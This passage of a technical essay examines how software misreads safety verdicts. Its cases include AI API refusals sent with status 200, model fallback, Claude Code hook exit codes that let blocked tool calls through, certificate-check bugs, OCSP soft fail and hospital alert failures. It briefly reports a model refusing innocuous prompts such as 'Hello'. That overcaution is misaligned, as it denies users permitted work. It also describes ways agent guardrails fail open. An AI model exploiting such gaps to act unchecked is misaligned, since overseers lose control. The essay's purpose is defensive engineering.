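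When Azure's filter is unavailable, the gate receives a genuine list and handles it correctly. The missing verdict does little harm here, but the same client could pass unfiltered text to users of a children's chat service. The two replies with status 400 stop the process. The gate receives nothing and staff get an alert, although they may first look for a malformed request, which can also cause a 400.

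Developers have run into these differences. In pamims's *Should Content property ever come back null with FinishReason=ChatFilter*, a developer describes getting a reply with no content and no error, and asks whether this is a bug or something the program should detect. In *We noticed this issue happening a couple of time*, a team whose software already handled Azure's 400 errors was surprised when some filtered replies arrived in a different form. The team suspected Helicone, a service it sent its requests through, but the reply it posted resembles the one Microsoft documents for a blocked answer.

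Checking only the finish reason also fails. In a forum thread, *Azure OpenAI API return KeyError*, a developer whose program could not find the `content` field was advised to check the finish reason, but then found that this check missed blocked prompts, which produce an error instead of a finish reason.

Even the providers' sample programs can mislead. One of AWS's sample clients for guardrails checks the stop reason and prints the trace, but it still ends with "Finished generating text with model" after a block, because it prints that line whenever the API raises no error. Anthropic advises programmers to always check the stop reason, but a sample function on the same page, `get_complete_response`, checks only whether the answer reached its length limit. If Claude refuses, the function returns an empty or partial answer without warning. The omission is understandable because the function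 is there to show how to continue a truncated answer, but programmers who copy it could miss refusals.

### Whether a refusal should have a status of 200

The main argument for returning 200 for a refusal is that the service worked as specified. Anthropic distinguishes errors, which mean the service failed to process a request, from stop reasons, which explain why Claude stopped. On this view, a refusal is one of the results the service is designed to give, as detecting a virus is for a virus scanner. But the distinction isn't entirely clear, because Anthropic also describes successful replies as containing "valid content", and a refusal may contain none.

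There are also technical reasons why a blocked answer can come with a 200. A service that streams an answer piece by piece sends the HTTP status before the text, so it cannot change the 200 if a classifier stops the answer halfway. Microsoft says that in an optional mode of Azure's filter, the verdict can arrive about 1,000 characters after the offending text. A single status also cannot describe a reply that contains one permitted answer and one blocked one.

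The other argument for returning 200 is that it discourages automatic retries. Many programs resend a request after an error, on the assumption that the problem is temporary, but Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same model will usually produce another refusal. Each attempt counts against the customer's rate limit, and in some policy areas Anthropic charges for it even if Claude wrote nothing.

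This argument works better against some HTTP status codes than others. Google recommends waiting and retrying when the service is overloaded (503), but changing the input after a safety block. A program that follows this advice won't keep sending the same blocked request. Defenders of 200 can answer that a 400 is ambiguous too, because Google's new interface also uses it for malformed requests and disabled billing. A program still has to read the error code as well as the status to know what to do.

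The argument against returning 200 for a refusal is that most web monitoring software counts it as a success. Anthropic acknowledges this, warning that "monitoring built on error rates or 5xx responses never sees it". If a filter began refusing a fifth of a company's requests, an error dashboard would show no change. tianpan.co's *The Finish Reason Your Code Never Inspects* (2026) compares ignoring the finish reason to ignoring HTTP status codes, except that standard monitoring catches only the second mistake. Anthropic recommends recording every refusal as a separate event, but that helps only developers who know to do it.

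Defenders are right that a program has to read the stop reason anyway. An answer cut off at the length limit also has a status of 200, and no error code would catch a refusal that Claude wrote as ordinary prose. The status cannot report every problem, but that is no reason to withhold an error when the service knows it has blocked the whole request.

The stronger argument against 200 is that a careless program can do more harm after a 200 than after an error. In the example above, the client handled a 400 crudely but safely, while after a 200 it passed an empty string to a program that approved the code. An error in the 400s therefore seems the better choice for a single answer that the service has not begun to send. A streamed answer needs a signal inside the stream, whatever the provider prefers. Google's new interface sends an error event there, which a program is less likely to overlook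 than a field at the end of an apparently normal reply.

Customers can change the signal a provider sends by using a gateway, a program that relays requests between a company's software and its model providers. One gateway, agentgateway, turns a Bedrock block into a 403, the HTTP code for "forbidden", and sends the preset message as the body of the reply. The developers of another, Bifrost, changed it to return an error when Gemini blocks a prompt. Such translation can protect carelessly written clients, but a programmer who has read only the provider's documentation may expect the wrong signal.

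### When another model answers

Anthropic also lets customers avoid many refusals through *fallback*, in which a second model tries a request that the first one declined. If the customer turns this on, Anthropic's server resends the request and returns a single reply. For example, if Claude Fable 5 declines a request, Claude Opus 4.8 may answer it. The reply then has a status of 200 and the stop reason `end_turn`, as it would if the first model had answered. The refusal appears instead in a `fallback` block within the content, and the `model` field names the model that answered.

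With fallback, a refusal applies only to one model's handling of the request, not to the request itself. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area, based on what the model can do, so a request that is too risky for a very capable model may be acceptable for a weaker one. The second model has its own safeguards and can also refuse. In the code-review example, fallback would often replace the dangerous empty string with a real list of faults, but the list would come from a different model, which the company might never have tested for the job.

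With fallback on, a final `refusal` can mean that every available model declined, that Anthropic recommends no fallback for that policy area, or that the second model was too busy to try. In the last case, the server returns the first model's refusal, and the caller should retry later with the second model, which is named in the `recommended_model` field. A program that ignores this field could give up on a request that the second model would have answered.

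A program that counts only `fallback` blocks will underestimate how often the second model answers. After one refusal, the server can send later requests in the same conversation directly to the second model for about an hour, and those replies have no `fallback` block because no model declined the request. To find them, the program has to check `usage.iterations`, which records the models that ran. The fallback setting also doesn't cover calls that a tool makes to a model, so an agent's own request may get an answer while a similar request from one of its tools gets a refusal.

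Users may not notice a fallback, even though Anthropic describes fallbacks as visible because the reply names the model that answered. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a report by Mike Famulare, a research scientist, that Claude Code made a "silent switch to Opus 4.8" after inputs as harmless as "Hello". A program can read the model's name from a field in the reply, but a person sees it only if the harness displays it.

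Organisations that test AI models have treated these answers in different ways. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers in Fable 5's results, which produced a blended score for two models. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. A separate log recorded the switch, so an evaluator who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with work that Opus had done.

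## Codes and words whose meaning depends on convention

A program can read every field in a reply and still misread the verdict if it applies the wrong convention. A programmer who writes hooks for Claude Code may have to know several conventions. The difference between exit codes 1 and 2 mattered in the case of the deleted folder, but the rules also depend on what the script prints, which event triggers it and, on Windows, whether the computer has Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style scripts.

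### The rules for a hook

A hook script can report a decision through its exit code or by printing a JSON object with a value such as `allow` or `deny`. The table, based on Anthropic's current documentation, shows how Claude Code normally combines the two when a script runs before a tool call. "Proceeds" means the script doesn't stop the call, although a permission rule still might.

| The script prints | Exit code 0 | Exit code 2 | Any other exit code |
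|---|---|---|---|
| a valid JSON object | the JSON decides | blocked, even if the JSON contains `allow` | the JSON decides |
| broken JSON | proceeds, with an error notice | blocked | proceeds, with an error notice |
| plain text or nothing | proceeds | blocked | proceeds, with an error notice |

Exit code 2 blocks the call whatever the script prints. A script that exits with code 1 blocks the call if it prints a valid `deny`, approves it if it prints a valid `allow`, and otherwise leaves the decision to the permission rules. Anthropic advises programmers to use either exit codes alone or code 0 with JSON in each script.

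Claude Code can miss a refusal even when a script issues it correctly. Suppose a script prints a valid `deny` and exits with 0, but the user's shell prints "Welcome back" every time it starts. The output no longer begins with a brace, so Claude Code treats all of it as plain text. It handles this as a successful run with no decision and shows no error notice.

The sample script in an older version of Anthropic's documentation exits with 1 when it can't read its input, so the command runs unchecked. This does little harm in the sample, which only steers Claude towards a faster search program. But if a programmer copied its structure for a security rule, commands the rule was meant to block could run whenever the check failed.

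Claude Code gives most scripts ten minutes to finish. If a script takes longer, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and sends the tool call on to the permission rules. The tool call also goes on to the permission rules if the script's path is mistyped, because the script never starts. However, a script that runs before a model change blocks the change if it times out, and a timed-out check written with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, blocks the tool call.

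A hook can also be a web service. To block an action in Claude Code, the service has to return a status in the 200s and put the refusal in a JSON body. Claude Code treats any status outside the 200s as a fault in the hook and lets the action proceed. That includes a 403, which a programmer might expect to mean refusal, as it does in agentgateway.

Since version 2.1.295, users have been able to change these defaults with the `onFailure` setting. Setting it to `"block"` stops the action if a script or web service fails to start, times out, prints broken JSON or returns an error code. Code 1 then blocks a tool call even if the script also printed `allow`. This would have prevented the folder's deletion. The refusal that followed "Welcome back" still wouldn't have taken effect, because Claude Code doesn't count plain text with code 0 as a failure.

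On Windows, the default can depend on other software. If Claude Code can't find Git Bash and the user hasn't set `onFailure`, a hook script that fails before a tool call can block that call. Once someone installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same failure may let the call through. Someone who tested the hook before the installation would have no obvious reason to retest it.

### When "true" is bad news

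A signal with two values has a polarity, meaning that one value is good news and the other is bad. In a moderation result, `"flagged": true` is bad news and `"passed": true` is good news, so a program that switches from one field to the other has to reverse its test. Zero can also be good or bad news. As a Unix exit code it means success, but in the programming language C it counts as false, and many C functions return it to report a failure.

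When a language model acts as the check, the polarity can depend on the wording of a question. Suppose a website asks a model "Is this message acceptable?" and publishes the message if the answer is "yes". Someone later changes the question to "Does this message break the rules?" but leaves the program alone:

```python
answer = ask_model("Does this message break the rules?", message)
if answer == "yes":
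    publish(message)
```

The website now publishes abuse and holds back everything else. Users would probably complain soon, because ordinary messages would not appear. A polarity error is harder to notice when it affects only a rare answer, or when the program happens to treat the ordinary case correctly.

In Claude Code, the effect of a script's exit code 2 depends on the event that triggered the script. Before a tool call, it prevents the call. After a tool call, it only shows Claude the script's error message, because the tool has already run. When Claude is about to finish, code 2 makes it keep working. A programmer who wants to halt the agent after a failed test could therefore write a script that keeps it running. Printing `"continue": false` halts it.

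Polarity errors also occur in code that checks certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) describes a chain of three settings with alternating polarity in an iPhone app from the cloud company Rackspace. A switch called `validateSSLSwitch` controlled a setting called `ignoreSSLValidation`, which in turn controlled `ValidatesSecureCertificate`. The app never showed users the switch, so it kept its initial value of zero, which meant "don't validate". That turned `ignoreSSLValidation` on and `ValidatesSecureCertificate` off. `ValidatesSecureCertificate` was on by default, so the app would have been safe if the developers had left that setting alone.

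### Searching for part of a word

A program that looks for the word "safe" in a moderation model's reply will also find it in "unsafe":

```python
if "safe" in reply:
    publish(message)
```

A program that searches a reply for "unsafe" would miss "not safe". A more reliable program compares the entire reply with the exact expected word and treats anything else as a missing verdict.

Apache Libcloud, a Python library for managing cloud servers, had an error of this kind in its certificate check. It searched for the certificate's name anywhere inside the server's name, when it should have tested whether the two names were the same. Georgiev and colleagues found that a certificate for `oogle.com` therefore passed as one for `google.com`, so the owner of `oogle.com` could have impersonated Google to a program that used the library. Libcloud's developers fixed the check after the researchers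 reported the error.

Claude Code's *matchers*, the patterns that determine which tools trigger a hook, can match too many tools or too few. The pattern `Edit.*` also matches the tool `NotebookEdit`, because Claude Code looks for a match anywhere in the name, so the hook may run more often than its author intended. The pattern `mcp__memory` matches none of the tools from a server called "memory", though it looks as if it should match them all. It contains no special characters, so Claude Code compares it with whole tool names. A security hook with this pattern never runs. Anthropic's documentation says to add `.*` at the end.

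### Certificate checks in practice

Certificates protect a connection against an attacker who intercepts it and poses as the server. A program using SSL, the encryption protocol since renamed TLS, must check that a trusted authority signed the server's certificate and that the certificate names the right server. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether programs other than web browsers made both checks. They did not test related checks, such as whether an authority had since revoked the certificate.

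The researchers redirected each program's connections to their own server, which presented three certificates. The server had signed two itself, one with the correct name and one with a wrong name. A trusted authority had signed the third, but for a different website, `AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us`. A correct program would have refused all three. When a program accepted one, the researchers examined its code to find out why.

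Amazon's and PayPal's payment libraries, the Android app of Chase bank and the chat program Trillian all failed, even though the SSL libraries they relied on were mostly correct. The researchers mainly blamed programmers' misunderstanding of the SSL libraries' options and return values, which they attributed to the libraries' design.

Their best-known example is an option in cURL, a library for transferring data over the internet. The option, `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST`, controls whether cURL checks the server's name. At the time it accepted three values:

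- 0 turned the check off.
- 1 checked only that the certificate contained some name.
- 2, the default, checked that the name was the right one.

A similarly named option, `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER`, took true or false. Amazon's programmers set both options to `true`. The programming language PHP converts `true` to 1, so their attempt to turn the check on replaced the other option's safe default with an unsafe value. PayPal made the same mistake in April 2012 while fixing an earlier version that had turned off both checks.

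Two of the other failures came from return values. Trillian used OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whose connection function can return 1 even if the certificate is bad. Trillian never called the separate function that gives the verdict on the certificate. Like the client in the previous section that checked only for HTTP status 200, it mistook a delivery status for a verdict. The text browser Lynx did check for certificate errors, but only when the checking function in its library, GnuTLS, returned a negative number. For a certificate from an untrusted authority, GnuTLS returned zero and put the error in a separate variable, so Lynx missed it.

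The study shows that well-resourced companies made these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes were, because it catalogues broken programs without estimating a failure rate. Several programmers had turned certificate checks off on purpose, often because the checks interfered with testing, and then shipped the program without turning them back on, so those failures weren't misreadings.

### The minus one that passed as success

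OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009) describes a similar mistake in OpenSSL itself (CVE-2008-5077). The function `EVP_VerifyFinal` checks a digital signature, which in this case proves that a server holds the key named in its certificate. It returns 1 if the signature is valid, 0 if it is invalid and −1 if an error prevents the check. Some calling code rejected a signature only if `!result` was true. In C, that is true only when `result` is zero, so the code did not reject the signature when the function returned −1.

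| State | Returned value | Does `!result` reject it? | Does `result <= 0` reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | 1 | no | no |
| Invalid signature | 0 | yes | yes |
| Error during the check | −1 | no | yes |

A malformed signature caused an error, the function returned −1, and the calling code accepted the signature as good. An attacker could therefore pass the check with a malformed signature, but not with a well-formed one that was incorrect. The flaw affected connections to servers whose certificates used DSA or ECDSA keys, but not RSA keys.

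The function's three return values were distinct and documented, so the signal was not overloaded. The calling code applied a rule meant for two values. OpenSSL's repair corrected checks in ten of its own files, including some that called other functions. oCERT, a group that helped coordinate the repairs, listed nine more packages that also misread the results of OpenSSL's signature functions. They included NTP, which sets computers' clocks over a network, BIND, which looks up internet addresses, and software for Belgian electronic identity cards.

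### Errors that programmers noticed and mishandled

A programmer can also interpret an error correctly and then do nothing useful about it. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five systems that store and process large amounts of data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 44 of those (92 percent), the software had explicitly reported a nonfatal error, and the code for handling it was wrong.

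In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error or only logged it. The database HBase, for example, lost data when it failed to split a large table. It logged "split failed" and continued, although it had already removed the old table's entry and had not created the new ones.

Other programs overreacted to errors. In the file system HDFS, the code treated all errors like the one that justified a shutdown, so a brief fault in a central server caused every storage server to shut down. Although this was a right-side error, it took down the whole system.

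In these failures, unlike the OpenSSL flaw, the programmers had nearly always noticed the possible error. Yuan and colleagues found only one case where the code didn't check for it at all. They suggest this is partly because most of the systems are written in Java, which forces programmers to write something for many kinds of error. An interface can apparently make programmers acknowledge an error without making them handle it well.

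The 92 percent figure applies only to catastrophic failures. Incorrect error handling played a part in 25 percent of the others. The sample also leaves out errors that programs handled correctly, because nobody reports those as failures, so it provides little evidence of how often programmers get error handling wrong.

The researchers wrote a program called Aspirator that searches Java code for empty error handlers and a few similar faults. In nine systems, it found 121 bugs and 379 doubtful practices, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers estimate that it could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems they had studied.

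### Careless programmers or misleading interfaces

cURL's developers initially blamed the programmers. Georgiev and colleagues had called the library's interface "almost perversely bad", and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg (2012), complained on the project's mailing list that they had published a paper instead of sending a patch or a bug report. A comment in curl's source code begins "Obviously people are not reading documentation". The comment is fair as far as it goes, because the manual did explain the three values.

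The developers nevertheless changed the interface. According to curl's documentation, version 7.28.1 began rejecting the value 1 with an error and leaving the option unchanged. A program that set the option to `true` and ignored the error therefore kept the safe default. Since version 7.66.0, curl has treated 1 and 2 alike, so the line that had made Amazon's library unsafe now works as intended.

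The pattern of mistakes also suggests that carelessness isn't the full explanation. Careless programmers should make many different mistakes, but Amazon and PayPal both set the same option to the same wrong value, and OpenSSL's own developers misread a return value in the same way as outsiders. This evidence is somewhat selective, because investigators searched for other programs with the OpenSSL mistake and didn't report how many had avoided it. Still, better documentation seems unlikely to be enough when even a library's own developers misread its results.

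The case for carelessness is stronger in testing. Georgiev and colleagues say that ordinary tests should have revealed most of the faults, and that many of the programs had obviously never been tested with a certificate from the wrong server. Edge (2012), reporting on the study for the Linux news site LWN, likewise criticised both the lack of testing and the design of the libraries.

Missing tests also help explain why so many of these errors were on the dangerous side. In everyday use, almost all the certificates a program receives are valid. If it wrongly rejects them, it doesn't work and somebody repairs it, whereas a program that wrongly accepts bad certificates appears to work until an attack. In the notation used earlier, a programmer who tests only the permitted state learns only that *d*(*e*(*s*)) is correct for that state.

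The interface therefore explains the cURL and OpenSSL mistakes better than carelessness does, and the lack of testing explains how they reached users. Carelessness better explains empty error handlers and checks that programmers turned off and forgot. Changing an interface once can protect many programs. Testing is still necessary when the interface can't change, and a single test of the blocked state would expose many of these errors. For example, a Claude Code user can make a hook script exit with its intended refusal code and see whether the tool call stops.

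### Code written by language models

Language models now write much of the code that reads such signals, and they may reproduce bad habits from the code they learned from. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that only about 3 percent of the human-written reference code explicitly handled exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program. The share in the models' code was also low. This suggests that models write code like their examples, but it is weak evidence that either kind of code is bad, because many short functions don't need to handle exceptions themselves.

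Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 pieces of code by seven models and found that the code often lacked basic input checks. They had selected code that failed to compile or run, so their results describe faulty code, not everything the models wrote. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) classifies problems in AI-written code and lists 13 cases of inadequate error handling and 73 of incorrect API use. Neither result shows whether models handle errors worse than people do.

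*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) used a scanner to look for code likely to conceal a failure. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in 955 files attributed to AI, and 0.242 in 955 files by people. The rate was higher for the AI-attributed files in all three programming languages that Parris tested. Parris suggests that training may be the cause, because human raters tend to mark down a program that crashes more than one that quietly returns a poor result.

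The comparison is suggestive, but the explanation remains a hypothesis because Parris did not vary how any model was trained. The scanner also applies fixed rules, and Parris acknowledges that some of the code it flags may be deliberate. The scanner reported 44 findings for every one from a language model that reviewed code for the same faults. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook concealed failures, but it could also mean that the scanner reports too many. The AI-written files and the rest also came from different projects (135 and 279, respectively), so the kind of software may account for part of the gap between them.

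Parris uses a short function that saves data to illustrate the problem. If the save succeeds, the function returns `"status": "ok"`. If it fails, the function writes a warning to a log and still returns `"status": "ok"`. The error was clear inside the function, but the program that called it receives an overloaded signal.

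## Missing verdicts, and whether to proceed or refuse

A program that returns "ok" after a failed save has at least caught the error. A safety check can also produce no verdict, because it crashed, had no rule for the case, or never ran. The person or program that acts next has to decide what the missing verdict means.

Suppose a bank screens payments against sanctions lists and shows its clerks the results in a box headed "Matches". The box can be empty for four reasons.

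| What happened | Example | What the clerk should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, nothing found | the payee's name matched nothing on the lists | release the payment |
| Checked, no opinion | the service has no list for the payee's country | consult another source |
| Could not check | the service timed out | try again, and meanwhile hold or release the payment |
| Never checked | payments from a new mobile app bypass the service | connect the app and screen its past payments |

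The empty box is an overloaded signal with four possible meanings. Only the first, that the payee is clear, is a verdict, so the obvious reading is justified in one case out of four. A service could use different words for the first three, but a check that never ran produces no output. Somebody else has to notice that the result is missing, for example by comparing the number of payments with the number of screening results.

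### Systems that name the missing verdict

XACML is a language in which organisations write rules about who may use which files and services. One program evaluates the rules and returns a decision, which another program enforces. Under the XACML standard, published by OASIS, the decision is Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate means that an error interrupted the evaluation. If a hospital's only rule lets doctors read patient records, a doctor who asks for a record gets Permit, and a request for the canteen menu gets NotApplicable. If the directory of staff roles is down, a request for a record gets Indeterminate.

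An XACML policy check can also return NotApplicable, when no rule covers the request, or Indeterminate, when the check fails, and the enforcing program has to handle both. In XACML 1.0, OASIS listed "NotApplicable results" among the security threats, alongside replayed and altered messages. A program that refuses only when it receives Deny would let through every request that the rule writers forgot. The International Telecommunication Union's edition (ITU, 2013) includes a way of combining policies called Deny-unless-permit, which gives Permit if any policy permits the request and Deny otherwise. This leaves the program with two answers to handle, but an administrator can no longer tell from a Deny whether a rule forbade the request or the check failed, for example because the staff directory was down.

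Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that does similar work, reports less obviously that no rule applied. policydev (2025), an unofficial guide, gives the example of a policy that allows a request if the user's role is `admin`. For a guest, the result is *undefined* rather than `false`. OPA's web interface returns an undefined result as a reply with status 200 and no `result` field. A program will let the guest in if it refuses only when `result` is `false`, but not if it proceeds only when `result` is `true`.

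The usual remedy is the line `default allow := false`, which Open Policy Agent (OPA) includes in the sample policy for its TypeScript library. But an undefined result can also hide a fault, because a failed check can look the same as a policy with no verdict. Styra's *Preview API* documents an option that returns an error instead of an undefined result when one of OPA's built-in functions fails.

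The default line doesn't protect a policy that allows everyone who is not on a blocklist. If the blocklist lookup fails, the statement "this user is on the blocklist" is undefined. OPA's `not` operator turns undefined into true, so the policy admits everyone.

ONAP, a project that automates telecoms networks, at first translated OPA's results into PERMIT, DENY and INDETERMINATE. It later dropped those labels and passed on OPA's output directly, leaving the recipient to interpret it.

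Website owners use robots.txt files to list the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, should leave alone. The standard for these files, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, lets a crawler visit the whole site if a request for the file returns an HTTP status in the 400s, such as 404 for a file that doesn't exist. If the server returns a status in the 500s or the network fails, the crawler must assume that the owner has forbidden everything. If the failure lasts a long time, for example 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as absent or keep using an old copy.

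This distinction makes sense because a missing file is evidence of what the owner wants. An owner who wanted to keep crawlers out would probably have written one. A broken server provides no such evidence, since it may hold a file that restricts them.

But the 400s also include 403, "forbidden", so under the standard, an owner who accidentally blocks access to robots.txt opens the site to crawlers. This probably does little harm if the other pages also return 403. Koster and colleagues warn that the file is no substitute for real access control.

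### When browsers took no answer for a yes

A certificate authority can revoke a website's certificate before it expires, for instance after someone steals the site's key. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser connecting to a site asks the authority for the certificate's status. The protocol has separate replies for "good", "revoked" and "unknown", as well as error codes such as "try later", but none of these can cover the case in which the browser receives no response.

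Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* describes two ways a browser can handle a certificate whose status it can't determine. It can assume that the certificate is invalid (a *hard fail*) or valid (a *soft fail*). Mozilla said it aimed to fail hard as far as possible, but the Firefox setting that requires an OCSP answer was off by default. Chung (2018) notes that browsers can choose to continue without a reply.

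Soft fail works well when a server breaks down by chance but badly against an attacker. Someone who impersonates a website with a stolen certificate usually controls the victim's connection and can stop the browser's OCSP request from reaching the certificate authority. The blog Insufficient Coffee (2020) says that OCSP "fails unsafe" if an adversary controls the connection.

Software could treat even a reply with no verdict as approval. In *Defeating OCSP With The Character '3'*, Marlinspike (2009) reported that most OCSP software accepted "try later" without warning the user, although an attacker could forge that reply. Mozilla's developers closed the corresponding bug report, bsterne's *OCSP bypass with tryLater in responseStatus*, as invalid. By 2021, however, Firefox showed an error for both "try later" and "unknown", according to Mozilla.

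Browsers interpreted the "try later" reply differently. A web server can fetch the certificate authority's reply and attach it to its certificate, a practice called *stapling*. In mt's *tryLater OCSP response causes hard failure when stapled*, a user describes a site that had stapled a "try later" reply. Chrome and Edge loaded the page, but Firefox refused to load it.

Browsers also accepted certificates without checking whether they had been revoked. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, stopped putting OCSP addresses in its new certificates, so browsers that relied on OCSP could not check their revocation status. A user pointed out on Mozilla's bug tracker that Firefox was accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates as a result.

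Aas (2025) announced in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt had switched the service off entirely on 6 August 2025. The main reason was privacy, because each OCSP request reveals to the certificate authority which site a person is visiting. According to Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025), another authority postponed its shutdown to 1 May 2026 because customers wanted more time.

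Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). It can then check a certificate without waiting for a server to answer. This doesn't settle whether a browser should soft-fail or hard-fail when no answer comes, but it makes that situation much rarer. The list can be up to half a day out of date, so a certificate revoked an hour ago may still look valid.

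Chrome's equivalent list contained about 35,000 of the 4 million revocations, or roughly 1 percent. If a certificate is missing from Firefox's list, the browser has checked it and found no revocation, whereas a certificate missing from Chrome's list is much closer to unchecked.

### Two alarms that went quiet

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

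A synthetic voice called "stall" continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit from his rest break, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning depended on sensors that measure the wings' angle to the air and need enough airflow to work. If all three measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and the warning could not sound. Silence could therefore mean that the aircraft was flying normally or that it was too slow for the warning to work.

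This made the warning respond backwards to the controls. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning returned. When he raised it, the readings became invalid again and the warning stopped. The BEA found that he appears to have responded to the returning warning at least twice by raising the nose. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that pulling up was helping.

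The silence did not cause the stall, and the crew had not responded correctly to the 54 seconds of warning before it. The co-pilots had no training in recovering from a stall at high altitude, and another display may have been showing commands to raise the nose. The investigators thought it was probably too late to recover when the captain came back, but they said the intermittent warning may have made it considerably harder for him to understand the situation.

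The designers included the 60-knot rule to prevent false warnings, a real concern because other crews had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings in cruise as spurious. But under the rule, the warning went silent when it lacked data, when a separate indication could have shown that it was unavailable. BEA recommended that the European regulator review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

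A hospital alert can stop appearing without anyone noticing. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated the automatic reminders in the patient records of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. One reminder prompted doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the reminder still checked for 40.

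At first the change had no visible effect. Existing patients kept the old code in their records, and new patients weren't due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. After that the number of reminders slowly fell. Wright found the fault in February 2013, only because the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration. The researchers compared the actual number of reminders with a forecast based on periods when the system was working, and estimated that 9,774 were missing.

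They then plotted the history of all 201 active reminders and found a larger gap. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had not appeared for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to its rule, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should count. The conditions were therefore always false, and an estimated 176,708 reminders never appeared. The number of children affected is probably much lower, because one child's record can trigger the same reminder many times.

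A missing verdict also caused the opposite fault. Another reminder suggested aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who weren't taking one. After a server restart, the service that sorted drugs into classes began reporting the relevant classes as empty. The reminder system treated the empty classes as correct, so every patient with coronary artery disease appeared to be untreated. The system issued about 69,600 unnecessary reminders in 19 days.

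Users began complaining about the unnecessary reminders almost immediately, but the thyroid fault lasted more than three years. This difference matters because hospitals rely heavily on complaints. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds had them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only nine from ongoing tests. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

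Because the respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, the survey can't show how common malfunctions are in general. They could report only the faults they knew about, so the figures probably leave out some silent ones. The problem also occurs outside one hospital's home-made software. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine further cases from a variety of healthcare organisations, including some in which alerts failed to appear.

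### When to refuse without a verdict

A browser that uses soft fail is failing open, and one that uses hard fail is failing closed. The same choice arises in any system that can fail to get a verdict. Some providers choose for their customers. Microsoft, for example, returns unfiltered text when Azure's filter is down. Others let the user choose, as Anthropic does with the `onFailure` setting.

Three quantities determine which choice is cheaper for a given action:

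- *p* is the probability that a working check would have blocked the action.
- *D* is the cost of stopping an action needlessly.
- *L* is the loss from letting through an action that the check would have blocked.

Proceeding costs *L* with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pL*. Refusing costs *D* whenever the action was harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*. Refusing is cheaper when

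*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*D* + *L*) > *D*, and therefore

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Suppose a needless stop costs 10 and a wrongful pass costs 1,000. The threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent.

| Probability of a block | Expected cost of proceeding | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.00 | 9.98 | proceed |
| 0.99% | 9.90 | 9.90 | equal |
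| 2% | 20.00 | 9.80 | refuse |
| 10% | 100.00 | 9.00 | refuse |

The system should therefore refuse even when an action is 98 percent likely to be harmless. A clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* made the same point about alerts: "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable." A more serious danger raises *L*, which lowers the threshold.

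The formula assumes that the check's blocks are correct. If only half of them are justified, *p* should count only that half. The reason the verdict is missing also matters, because *p* is the probability of a block among actions without a verdict, which may differ from the probability among all actions.

For example, suppose one action in 1,000 is an attack and the check fails at random. Then about 0.1 percent of missing verdicts belong to attacks, and the system should proceed. Now suppose the check fails for one ordinary action in 100, but attackers can make it fail every time. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 attacks and about 1,000 ordinary actions will have no verdict. About 9 percent of the missing verdicts belong to attacks, so the system should refuse, even though attacks are no more common than before. Soft fail in OCSP is weak for the same reason, because attackers can make the check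 fail.

A system may also be able to try again or ask a person. If this reliably produces the right verdict, it is worthwhile when it costs less than both proceeding and refusing. A review that costs 5 is worthwhile at the threshold, where proceeding and refusing each cost 9.90, but not for an action with a 0.2 percent chance of a block, where proceeding costs 2. Reviewers are therefore most useful for cases close to the threshold.

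### The case against always refusing

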